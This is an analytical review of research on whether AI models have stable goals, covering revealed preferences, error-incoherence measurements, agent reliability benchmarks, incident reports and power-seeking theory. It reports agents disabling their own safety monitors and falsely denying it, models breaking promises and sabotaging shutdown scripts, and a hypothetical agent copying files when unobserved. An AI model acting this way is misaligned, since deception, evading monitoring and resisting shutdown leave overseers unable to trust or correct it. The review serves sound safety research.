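In both studies, the "actions" are descriptions that a model chooses from a list, so the tests compare one set of questionnaire answers with another. Games come closer to real decisions because a player's choice affects the payoffs. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* compares the moves that models publicly announce in one-round games with the moves they then make, and reports that leading models easily break their promises out of self-interest. This makes the promises seriously unreliable, but the models may still have consistent preferences, because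 a player who cares only about winning might announce one move to influence an opponent and then make another.

### Tests that find some transfer

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, found that models' reports about themselves predicted their behaviour. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. In separate sessions, the models had to pick one of two tasks and do it, and they tended to pick the one they had rated higher. The ratings also correlated at 0.33 to 0.41 with the quality of the work, as judged by another language model.

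The choices are good evidence that the ratings carry over to decisions about what to do. The link with quality is harder to interpret because the tasks differed, ranging from explaining code to counting from one to a billion. A model that gives the counting task a low rating may simply be predicting that it will do badly. Zhou and Ackerman make this point in reply to a comment on their post, and note that their own study kept the task the same and changed only the outcome.

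Nahum and colleagues also found that promising a $1,000 reward for a task made models more likely to choose it, but prompts meant to motivate them didn't consistently improve their work. Calling a task meaningless made their work worse. Similarly, Zhou and Ackerman found that harmful outcomes reduced quality and attractive ones didn't raise it.

Games that last several rounds are a harder test, because a player has to think ahead. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) studied three models in games of up to five rounds against a partner that followed a published rule. In one game, the players could contribute to a common fund. In another, they had to contribute enough to reduce the risk of a shared loss. In the third, they drew on a resource that could run out.

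The researchers fitted utilities to the models' choices in each game, and separately to their answers on 15 tests of social and environmental preferences, ten of them established and five that the researchers designed. The models gave their own earnings and another person's about equal weight in the tests, but gave their partner's earnings almost no weight in the games.

A single contribution shows how much this matters. Suppose it is the last round, and each token a player puts into the common fund returns 0.4 tokens to that player and 0.9 to the partner. Contributing a token costs the player 0.6. If a player weighs both people's earnings equally, and nothing else matters, the value of contributing it is

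0.5 × (−0.6) + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.15,

so the player should contribute everything. A player who cares only about their own earnings should contribute nothing. In the final rounds of all three games, all three models earned more for themselves than the utilities from the tests predicted.

Predictions from one game to another worked better. Abels and colleagues report that models of behaviour fitted in one game kept some predictive value in the others. Stable preferences may not explain all of this transfer, because the fitted models also included habits, such as a tendency to repeat the previous move, and the researchers carried these over to the new game along with the utilities.

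The weights also varied between games when the researchers told the models what to value. Some models were instructed to care only about the environment, which corresponds to a weight of 1 on environmental results. Their average fitted weight was 0.88 in the common fund game, 0.99 in the shared loss game and 0.42 in the resource game.

*The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) found that agents browsing websites were more likely to take actions that fitted a user's values when the prompt stated those values. For example, an agent acting for someone who values tradition might look for a family-owned business. This shows that a model can turn a value into a series of actions, but the value came from the user, so the result isn't evidence that the model has a goal of its own.

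When an agent's actions don't match its fitted preferences, researchers also need to know what it believed. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model how likely various possibilities are and what it would decide, then work out which costs best explain its decisions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses a small simulated world in which the best action is always known. The paper estimates the agent's beliefs from its reports and internal activity, and its preferences from its moves. This could help distinguish an agent that doesn't want to reach a place from one that is mistaken about where it is.

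## Evidence from errors and incidents: consistent goals or inconsistency

A system's mistakes are also evidence about its goals. If a system competently maximises a utility function that its designers did not intend, its failures should favour the same outcome each time. Suppose an AI agent that books flights has come to value filling one airline's seats. Customers will complain about different things, such as late arrivals or high fares, but the bad bookings will keep favouring that airline. An agent that merely gets confused will make unrelated errors, such as picking the wrong date for one customer and the wrong city for the next.

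The reverse inference, from consistent errors to a goal, is weaker. An agent may confuse Portland, Oregon with Portland, Maine every time without having a goal of sending people to Maine. Even when a goal explains the errors, several other goals may explain them equally well.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this prediction into a measurement. They generally gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

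error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the total error across all questions that comes from variance. A score of 0 means the model makes the same errors on every attempt, and 1 means its errors are all inconsistent.

Suppose two models each answer the same four questions 12 times, choosing from options A to D. One model, Steady, always gets three questions right and always gives the same wrong answer to the fourth. The other, Scattered, gets each question right nine times and picks each of the three wrong options once. Both are right 75% of the time.

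To score them, we write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. If A is correct, the right answer is (1, 0, 0, 0) and Scattered's average answer is about (0.75, 0.083, 0.083, 0.083). Its squared bias on each question is the squared distance between these:

0.25² + 3 × 0.083² ≈ 0.083.

Scattered's answers lie an average squared distance of about 0.417 from their own average, which is its variance. Steady has no variance, and its one wrong answer lies a squared distance of 2 from the right one. Over all four questions, the totals are:

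| Model | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Scattered | 2.00 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 83% |

If we took each model's most common answer, Scattered would get full marks and Steady would still get one question wrong. (Hägele and colleagues' main results use logarithms instead of squared distances, but they report similar patterns with both.)

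Error-incoherence is different from violating the axioms. The taxi passenger with cyclic preferences violates them, but might consistently pay for the same round trip every day. An agent that satisfies every axiom may answer differently each time if it is indifferent between the options. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) cites a likely example of such indifference. Models that have to choose which country's citizens to save often give varying answers, but when researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

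### Longer reasoning and more actions

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family on tasks including MMLU, a harder science exam called GPQA, repairs to real software, and questions such as whether a model would accept being switched off. In every setting, error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues call the dominance of variance on long tasks their most robust finding.

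When asked one question about being disconnected repeatedly, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every attempt, which is hard to reconcile with a stable desire to stay on. The researchers chose this question because its variance was among the highest in the data, so it isn't typical.

Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question by the median reasoning length. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although both groups were about equally accurate. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation but leaves others. For example, a short argument may lead to only one or two of the plausible answers to a question, while a long one could lead to any of them.

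Hägele and colleagues didn't test what causes the increase, but suggest that variation builds up over successive steps unless something corrects it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) fits this suggestion. It found that agents on long tasks rarely catch and correct their first mistake, which then affects the rest of the run. In about 43% of failed runs, no single mistake was the turning point, and the failure built up gradually.

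### Ensembling and reasoning budgets

Averaging several answers to the same question, known as ensembling, reduces variance. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, and bias stayed the same. If we averaged Scattered's answers in groups of five, its variance would fall from 1.67 to 0.33 and its error-incoherence from 83% to 50%. Ensembling is little help to an agent that acts in the world, because actions such as sending an email can't be averaged.

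Raising the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model reason for longer, also slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This does not contradict the finding about longer attempts, which compared attempts under the same budget. The researchers think a larger budget may help a model go back and correct its mistakes, but the reduction was much smaller than the difference between short and long attempts.

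### Larger models

The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 models showed no rise on the hardest questions.

Hägele and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they knew the goal exactly. They wrote a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface, and trained small networks, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate its steps. When the trained networks generated their own steps from 4,096 starting points, the larger ones finished closer to the lowest point. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned the goal before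 they learned to reach it reliably.

The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the smaller networks' bias came from a lack of ability. They drifted off course because they couldn't follow the path, and nothing suggests they were trying to reach a different point. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether capable systems will have unintended goals.

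The paper also reports a survey from a blog post by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), which proposed that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. Four people listed a total of 60 AI models, organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and six more ranked it by how well a single fixed goal explained each one's behaviour. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. The survey measured how 11 people saw these entities, not whether the entities undermine their own goals. A person with many interests is harder to describe with a single goal than a worm is, but may still pursue each interest well.

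### How accuracy affects the measure

Graham and colleagues found a more technical problem. They used the original code to score two made-up models that each repeated one answer eight times out of nine. The model whose repeated answer was right had an error-incoherence of 1.000, and the model whose repeated answer was wrong had 0.125.

The software tasks show why this happens. Suppose an agent's code passes a particular test with probability p. Under the formula that Hägele and colleagues use for these tasks, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p). So

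error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p.

For a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so it rises as the agent becomes more reliable. An agent that passes 90% of the time scores 0.9, and one that passes 20% of the time scores 0.2.

Graham and colleagues reanalysed the data from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families with four other measures, such as how often two attempts at the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family.

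Both results can be true. Suppose a small model gives 50 wrong answers out of 100, and 20 of the 100 differ from its usual answer to the same question. A larger model gives 10 wrong answers out of 100, and 6 of the 100 differ from its usual answer. Inconsistent answers have fallen from 20 to 6, but error-incoherence has risen from roughly 40% (20/50) to 60% (6/10). The number of inconsistent answers is more useful for predicting how often a model will be inconsistent, while error-incoherence is more useful for judging whether an observed failure will happen again.

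The finding about longer reasoning is more robust. Models were less accurate on the questions that took them longest, and lower accuracy alone would reduce error-incoherence. In the comparison of short and long attempts at the same question, the groups also had similar accuracy.

### What error-incoherence leaves out

A model can be unsafe even if most of its error is variance. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, but it could still have goals contrary to ours. Replying to the post, one of the "Hot Mess" researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested the more precise "cross-sample error-consistency". The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence", and in their own summary the researchers call its relationship with model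 intelligence inconsistent.

Bias also depends on which answer we count as correct. All the tasks with a bias score had a clear target, and Hägele and colleagues believe that what training rewarded on these tasks did not differ meaningfully from what developers wanted. Where the two do differ, they worry that bias would come to dominate, because a more capable model would get better at pursuing the wrong objective. These experiments hardly test that case, which is the one that concerns people who worry about an AI maximising an unintended utility function.

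An average can also hide a rare but consistent failure. Suppose an agent copies private files whenever its overseer is offline, which is the case in one run out of 100, and otherwise behaves well. If we score each run as good or bad and pool the runs, the agent's error-incoherence is 0.99, so the failures look like random accidents. They are perfectly consistent once we separate the runs by whether the overseer was online. Researchers can find this pattern only if they record when the overseer is online.

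### Later measurements

The models in the original study were among the strongest in summer 2025, but developers have since released much more capable ones. Graham and colleagues tested 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. They wrote 175 clear questions that were important or had an obvious answer, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. They asked each one 20 times and had another language model sort the answers into incompatible positions. On average, the models took the equivalent of 1.06 equally common positions per question.

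So current models rarely contradict themselves when a question is clear and the answer matters. The test was designed to flag only glaring contradictions, and it used short questions, so it doesn't measure how consistent these models are on long tasks.

Models that researchers had trained on narrow kinds of bad behaviour were much less consistent. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code took the equivalent of about 2.4 positions per question, and described itself in five incompatible ways when asked who it was. Another version, trained on harmless-looking facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography, often said it was Hitler, and was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?"

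Researchers use models like these as stand-ins for AI systems with bad goals. In these cases, training produced bad behaviour but not one stable bad character. Some of the least consistent models had also become worse at mathematics, so general damage may explain part of the inconsistency. Mixing ordinary examples into the training data restored consistency in two models trained on politically slanted economics answers.

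Agents on longer tasks are still unreliable. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) analysed 22 models that each attempted 108 tasks three times. In 515 of the 2,376 combinations of model and task, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), agents carried out emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, and 30.6% of combinations of model and task had mixed results over three attempts. Qwen3.7 Max and Gemini 3.5 Flash each succeeded on about 59% of attempts, but Qwen succeeded all three times on 50.7% of tasks, compared with 42.5% for Gemini.

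When an agent in the cockpit test failed by leaving out a step, it had often completed that step in another attempt at the same task. This was true of more than half the missing steps for 10 of the 12 models. These agents could do what the task required but didn't do it every time, which looks more like noise than a consistent aim.

### Reports of misbehaving agents

Evidence from real use is harder to interpret because nobody designed it as an experiment. In September 2026, OpenAI released reports on six incidents of agents misbehaving, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Four more followed in October. The company rated two incidents critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

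Later that month, OpenAI described two agents that had weakened safety monitoring while coding. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely told the user it hadn't removed the monitor. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no "satisfying explanation" yet. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company hadn't determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

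A single incident of this kind has at least three possible explanations. The agent may have a stable goal of avoiding oversight. It may be so persistent that it removes whatever gets in the way of its task. Or it may have misread an instruction that it would read correctly on most other attempts. Even a slip that happens in only one of every 10,000 runs will cause about 100 incidents in a million runs. An agent that keeps going in the wrong direction for many steps may also look determined when it has only failed to correct one early mistake.

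The false denial suggests concealment, but the agent may have been wrong about what it had done. Researchers could test this by asking agents about ordinary code that the agents had removed. If agents denied these removals as often as they denied removing monitors, the false denial would be weak evidence that the agent wanted to hide what it had done.

Repeating the job under different conditions would help to separate the explanations:

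| Test | Stable goal of avoiding monitoring | Over-persistence | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the original job | Usually weakens the monitor | Usually weakens the monitor | Rarely weakens it, and makes unrelated mistakes too |
| Give the agent a job that the monitor doesn't obstruct | Still weakens the monitor when it can | Leaves the monitor alone | Rarely weakens it |
| Put a different restriction in the way of the job | Usually respects the restriction | Often gets round it | Rarely breaks it |

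Suppose an agent that wants to avoid monitoring would weaken the monitor in 90% of runs, whether or not the monitor obstructs the job. Suppose also that an over-persistent agent would do so in 90% of runs when the monitor is in the way, but in only 5% when it isn't. If an agent weakens a monitor that is in the way, we can't tell from that one incident which kind of agent it is, because both kinds do this equally often. Ten runs in which the monitor doesn't obstruct the job would give much better evidence. The chance that the agent never weakens the monitor in those runs is about 60% if it is over-persistent, and one in ten billion if it wants to avoid monitoring.

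Researchers have used a similar test on shutdown resistance. Graham and colleagues describe an experiment in which models often sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a set of problems, which looked like self-preservation. When other researchers stated clearly in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the resistance largely disappeared. This suggests that the original instructions were ambiguous and that the models had no stable goal of staying on.

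OpenAI and Anthropic's explanation of some earlier incidents also supports over-persistence as a cause. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the companies placed much of the blame on minor operational mistakes and on tasks so difficult or impossible that they drove agents to "cheat". If the companies are right, agents should break fewer rules when given easier tasks, which researchers can test.

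Over-persistence may still be a consistent failure. The AI newsletter thezvi describes getting round restrictions to complete an assigned task as "the most classic alignment failure of all". Whether we call it consistent depends on how we score it. If ten agents each break a different rule to finish their work, their failures look inconsistent when we record which rule each one broke, but identical when we record only whether the agent broke a rule to finish.

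We can't tell from the published incidents how common any of these patterns is. OpenAI chooses what to disclose, and Fortune (2026) quotes the head of a watchdog group who says that US transparency laws wouldn't cover such events. Random errors should sometimes make an agent's monitoring stricter, but those cases would probably never be reported. To estimate how often agents weaken monitoring, and whether their mistakes weaken it more often than they strengthen it, researchers would need records of ordinary runs as well as alarming ones.

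OpenAI is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring. A model with a goal of avoiding oversight might behave well if it recognises the test, so the tests will be most informative if they closely resemble ordinary work. Reading the model's reasoning may not solve this problem. Fortune reports that, in OpenAI's evaluations of its Astra model, the written reasoning showed substantially less about potential misbehaviour than before.

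## Forecasting an AI system's goals under each reading

Repeated runs and incident reports show what AI agents have already done, but before giving an agent more freedom, people also need to know what it will do next. Suppose a company is considering an AI agent to order its supplies, and so far the agent has only answered questions about which of two orders it would prefer. The company wants to know whether the agent will choose the cheaper supplier when it spends real money. A utility function can help predict this whether it is read as an ideal or as a description, but each reading requires different assumptions.

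### What a descriptive forecast assumes

On the descriptive reading, the evidence comes from the agent's own choices. Suppose researchers have fitted a utility function to its answers, and the function ranks cheaper orders higher. To predict real orders from this, the forecaster needs three premises:

1. The function fits, meaning that it also predicts answers the researchers held back.
2. The function is stable, meaning that it still describes the agent when it places real orders.
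3. The forecaster knows what the agent will believe about those orders, including which supplier it will think is cheaper.

Language models often satisfy the first premise. The second is less certain, because Zhou and Ackerman's fitted utilities predicted models' answers but not how well the models wrote. The third is easy to forget. An agent that wants to save money will still pick the more expensive supplier if it misreads the price list. Bellot, Richens and Everitt proved that an observer who knows a maximiser's goal may still be unable to predict its choices in a new setting.

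An observer who knows an agent's goal can infer its beliefs from its choices. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) illustrates this with an agent that wants to cure a patient. A hidden factor determines which of two treatments works. Experimenters vary the probability α that the factor is present, tell the agent each value, and note the value at which it switches treatments.

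For example, suppose the agent believes that treatment A cures a share a of patients with the factor, that treatment B cures a share b of patients without it, and that neither helps anyone else. It should switch when

αa = (1 − α)b.

If the agent switches at α = 0.4, then a/b = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so it must think that A's cure rate among patients with the factor is 1.5 times B's cure rate among the others. This inference works only if the agent chooses almost perfectly however the experimenters change the situation and the experimenters know its goal, and the company can't assume either.

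### What misplaced confidence costs

Forecasters often measure their accuracy with the *Brier score*. This is the mean squared difference between the probabilities they gave and what happened, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has probability q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

Here is an illustration with two numbers from Zhou and Ackerman's study. Their utilities predicted about 94% of held-out choices, but entries written for the higher-utility outcome won only 51.2% of decided comparisons. Imagine a forecaster who carries the first figure over and gives each of those entries a 94% chance of winning. The expected score is

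0.512 × 0.06² + 0.488 × 0.94² ≈ 0.43.

Someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25, so the confident forecaster does much worse than a person who knows nothing about the model's preferences. (The two figures measure different things. The example shows what such a mistake would cost, not that anyone made it.)

A forecaster who isn't sure whether the utilities will transfer can allow for this. Suppose the true rate in the new setting is equally likely to be 94% or 51.2%. The best forecast is then the average, 72.6%. These are the expected scores:

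| Forecast | If the true rate is 94% | If the true rate is 51.2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 0.056 | 0.433 | 0.245 |
| 72.6% | 0.102 | 0.296 | 0.199 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

If transfer is as likely as not, a forecast of 94% is hardly better than one of 50%, and the compromise is clearly better than both. But the forecaster has to estimate the chance of transfer, and a good fit in the first setting doesn't provide that estimate.

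### What a normative forecast assumes

On the normative reading, the forecaster starts from a standard of good choice and concludes that if the agent meets the standard, prefers cheaper orders and knows the prices, it will choose the cheaper supplier. Because this follows from the standard, we can be sure of it without observing the agent, but for the same reason it isn't yet a forecast about the agent.

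Let M be the claim that the agent comes close to the standard with that utility and those beliefs, and let X be the predicted action. Then

P(X) = P(M) × P(X if M) + P(not M) × P(X if not M).

Utility theory gives only the probability that an agent will behave in a certain way if it meets the theory's ideal. If that probability is 1 and the agent has a 30% chance of meeting the ideal, the overall probability of the behavior could be anything from 30% to 100%, depending on what the agent does when it falls short.

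No real agent fully meets the standard. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook on decision theory, imagines an offer of £100 for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. An ideal agent would answer "181 and 457", because this follows from arithmetic it already accepts. The ideal is also a poor guide to forecasting real chess matches, however strong the players. Two ideal players who cared only about winning would know how the game must end, so before the first move one would resign or they would agree to a draw.

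An agent that takes shortcuts may still choose ideally. The textbook points out that habits, plans and simple rules can lead to the best available choice with little effort. The supply agent, for example, might meet the standard just by sorting the price list.

### Bostrom's argument about resources and survival

The best-known forecast about AI goals is that most goals would give a system reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) first argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on an island. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a very intelligent system will share human values.

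Bostrom suggests three ways to predict what an AI system will do. If its designers can reliably give it a goal, we can expect it to pursue that goal. If it is a digital copy of a human mind, it may inherit that person's motives. And if we know almost nothing about its goal, we can look for steps that would help with nearly any goal.

Survival is one such step, since an agent can usually do more towards a future goal if it still exists. Keeping the same goal, reasoning better, and having better technology and more resources also help. Even a modest goal might not limit how many resources an agent uses. After making the 32 paperclips it wanted, a maximiser could keep using resources to check the count if it had no better use for them.

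Bostrom asks what intelligent AI systems would do, whether or not philosophers would call them fully rational. He assumes that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the steps that serve its goals, and so to take them. His argument therefore covers agents that have final goals and reason well about them. To apply it to a trained system, we need evidence that the system has such goals, that they extend into the future, and that nothing else it cares about outweighs the benefit of gaining resources or operating for longer.

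Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, focuses on the last of these. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. An agent might likewise benefit from power without pursuing it, or pursue some power without wanting enough to disempower humanity, so a forecaster needs separate evidence for each step.

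Bostrom also identifies limits on what the argument can predict. Software that can copy itself may not try to preserve any particular copy. Even if we know that an agent will seek resources, it may get them by a method we haven't thought of.

### Theorems about optimal policies

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave part of this argument a mathematical form. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and follows an optimal policy, meaning one that earns as much reward as possible. They define the power of a state s as

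POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward in state s, V*(s) is the most reward an agent can collect from s onwards, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The number γ is the value of a reward one step from now relative to the same reward now. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2. An agent in a room with two states can stay in whichever has the higher reward. The higher of the two rewards averages 2/3, so this agent has more power.

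Suppose the agent can choose between the room and being switched off, and cares only about its long-run average reward. It will choose "off" only if "off" has the highest reward of the three states. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to three states, and "off" gets the highest reward in two of them, so the optimal policy avoids shutdown in the other four. If the room had nine states, "off" would get the highest reward in only one in ten assignments.

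Turner and colleagues prove a general version. If you reassign any reward function's rewards to the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting functions favour ending up somewhere other than the shutdown state as favour shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal not to die straight away, including many unrelated to the game's score.

These results describe ideal agents. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that they haven't proved that superintelligent AI will seek power. They also weight every reassignment of rewards equally when they say "most", although designers try to choose good reward functions and some reassignments are more likely than others. A forecast about a trained system therefore needs evidence about how close its policy is to optimal and which goals its training tends to produce.

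Closeness matters because a limited agent can have different incentives from an ideal one. In another of the paper's examples, going left leads to two final states and going right leads to three, but two of those three each require one particular action out of an astronomical number. With the same random rewards as before, an ideal agent can expect a reward of 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right, so it has more power on the right. An agent that will never find the two hidden actions can expect only 1/2 on the right, so it is better off going left.

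Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to almost optimal policies. The extension helps only if the agent's shortfall is small compared with the difference in power between its options. In the example, the limited agent falls short by 1/4 on the right, while the ideal agent's two options differ by 1/12.

Thorstad objects to counting states at all. Suppose designers replace "off" with Dreamland, a network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has eight states and the working room has two, the best state will be in Dreamland eight times out of ten. By the same reasoning as before, most reward functions now favour Dreamland, and the designers have an easy fix. A defender could reply that a clever agent would see all the sheep-counting states as nearly the same. That seems right, but then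 the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will want, and the original argument relied on that number.

### An ideal agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow accepts much of Bostrom's starting point and imagines Sia, an ideally rational superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes between how useful something would be to have and whether it is wise to pursue it. For example, a billion pounds would help most people achieve their goals, but most people sensibly don't spend their lives trying to get it.

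In a single decision between any two acts with different expected consequences, such as seizing resources and leaving them alone, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. But Gallow finds three biases in more complicated decisions.

Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act with many possible results has an expected utility close to the average, so it is less often the best or worst option.

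Sia also tends to keep its desires. Suppose it will later choose between a and b, but could first have its desires changed so that it would certainly choose a. Changing its desires would lead to one outcome, a with new desires, while keeping them would let it choose the better of two, a or b with its present desires. If the values of these three outcomes are independent random draws from the same distribution, keeping its desires is the better choice two times out of three.

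Sia also favours acts that allow more choices later. If five prizes are offered on successive days and taking one ends the game, the first prize is Sia's favourite only one time in five, so Sia waits with 80% probability.

This last bias resembles Turner and colleagues' result, but it isn't a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Roulette offers more possible future choices, so the bias favours it. Gallow concludes that the three biases at best weakly support the view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

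Other philosophers dispute more of the argument. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Goal preservation is the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow found most plausible. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it means to promote a goal.

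Gallow's results weaken a forecast of danger, but they don't show that AI systems will be safe, because Sia is also an ideal agent. The results apply to a trained system only if training produces something like a random draw of desires. Gallow grants this only for the sake of argument, and suggests that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary. Gallow ends by calling for empirical work on which desires AI systems are likely to have, if they have any.

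### The case for starting from the ideal

Descriptive forecasts are also limited, because researchers can observe only existing systems, while many of the most important forecasts concern more capable ones. A utility function fitted to today's model may capture quirks that its successor won't share. Bostrom expects forecasts based on instrumental reasons to become more useful as systems become more intelligent, because more intelligent agents overlook fewer of those reasons. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold beyond optimal policies, and note that researchers in their field are trying to bring learned policies closer to optimal. The ideal may therefore be the best available guide to a system unlike any that researchers have tested.

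But the forecaster still has to estimate how far that system will be from the ideal. Suppose an agent close to the ideal would resist shutdown with a probability of 90%, and any other agent with a probability of 20%. If a future system has a 40% chance of being close to the ideal, the probability that it will resist is

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 48%.

If the chance is 80%, the answer is 76%. Two forecasters who accept the same theorem about ideal agents can still differ by this much.

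A system can also be close to the ideal in some situations and far from it in others. If competition makes systems coherent mainly in the choices they often face, as Bales argued, it will be hardest to estimate how close they are to the ideal when they face unprecedented choices. We could also know that a system is close to the ideal without knowing what it wants. For example, an ideal agent whose strongest wish was to obey its developers would let them switch it off.

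Researchers could measure how far the behavior of successive generations of AI systems departs from a normative model, then project the trend. This would be a descriptive forecast of how well the normative model will fit later systems.

### Adding a model of deviations

Behavioural economists often keep the basic structure of the ideal and add the ways people depart from it, as in prospect theory. Computer scientists do something similar when exact calculation is too hard. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes artificial agents that consider only the next few steps, and reports arguments that some quirks of human decision-making come from shortcuts like these.

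A short planning horizon can reverse a forecast about resources. Suppose acquiring extra computing power lowers an agent's utility by 2 points now and raises it by 10 points in a year. An agent that plans several years ahead will acquire it, but one that looks only a month ahead won't, because it doesn't count the later gain.

This method requires forecasters to know which deviations a system has. Economists spent decades measuring people's deviations, but AI systems may not share them. Prospect theory doesn't account for a model's tendency to choose option A, and the small reasoning model that Tak and colleagues studied showed little sign of loss aversion. A new model may also lack its predecessor's deviations, so the method suits forecasts about systems similar to those that researchers have already measured.

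### Predicting goals from training

Predicting a system's goals from how its developers train it would be better still. Levine notes that systems trained to earn a reward often don't adopt that reward as their goal, especially once they leave the training environment. No theory can yet predict a system's effective utility function from its training, but Levine says that such a theory "would be an important advance in AI safety".

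Thorstad describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it came to value collecting keys as well. In an environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. An observer who knew only its training rewards couldn't have determined whether it wanted keys, opened chests or both.

Thorstad expects systems with broader training to make fewer such errors, and points out that GPT-4o readily explained why hoarding keys would be a mistake. The point about breadth is plausible, but GPT-4o's explanation is weaker evidence of what it would do.

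In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to extend the results on optimal policies to trained agents. They assume that training gives an agent some goal consistent with its training rewards. The agent then meets a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on.

For any goal that favours shutdown here, we can swap the reward for being shut down with the reward for another new state that the agent can keep returning to. If the agent is patient enough, the resulting goal favours carrying on. It fits the training data just as well, because neither state appeared in training. Because there are many such states to swap, goals that favour shutdown are a small minority.

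Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this makes shutdown unlikely only if training is equally likely to produce each of these goals. Someone who has learned not to steal will walk past an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one. Listing more things they could do with the snake barely changes how likely they are to leave it alone. Today's models also apply what they have learned to new cases, though imperfectly, so a model with experience of similar requests may well accept a new request to shut down.

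*The Veto Variable* (2026) observes that Krakovna and Kramar replaced one idealisation with another. Their agent no longer has to be optimal in general, but it does have to learn a goal that fits its training and reason from that goal. To apply their result to a particular system, we would need to know whether the system has learned a goal at all, and how likely each candidate goal is, given the system's training. Levine's missing theory would supply those likelihoods.

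### Testing the system where people will use it

A simpler option is for the supply company to let the agent place a few hundred small orders and count how often the agent chooses the cheaper supplier. The company then doesn't need a utility function, and it doesn't have to assume that the agent's answers to questions will carry over to its purchases.

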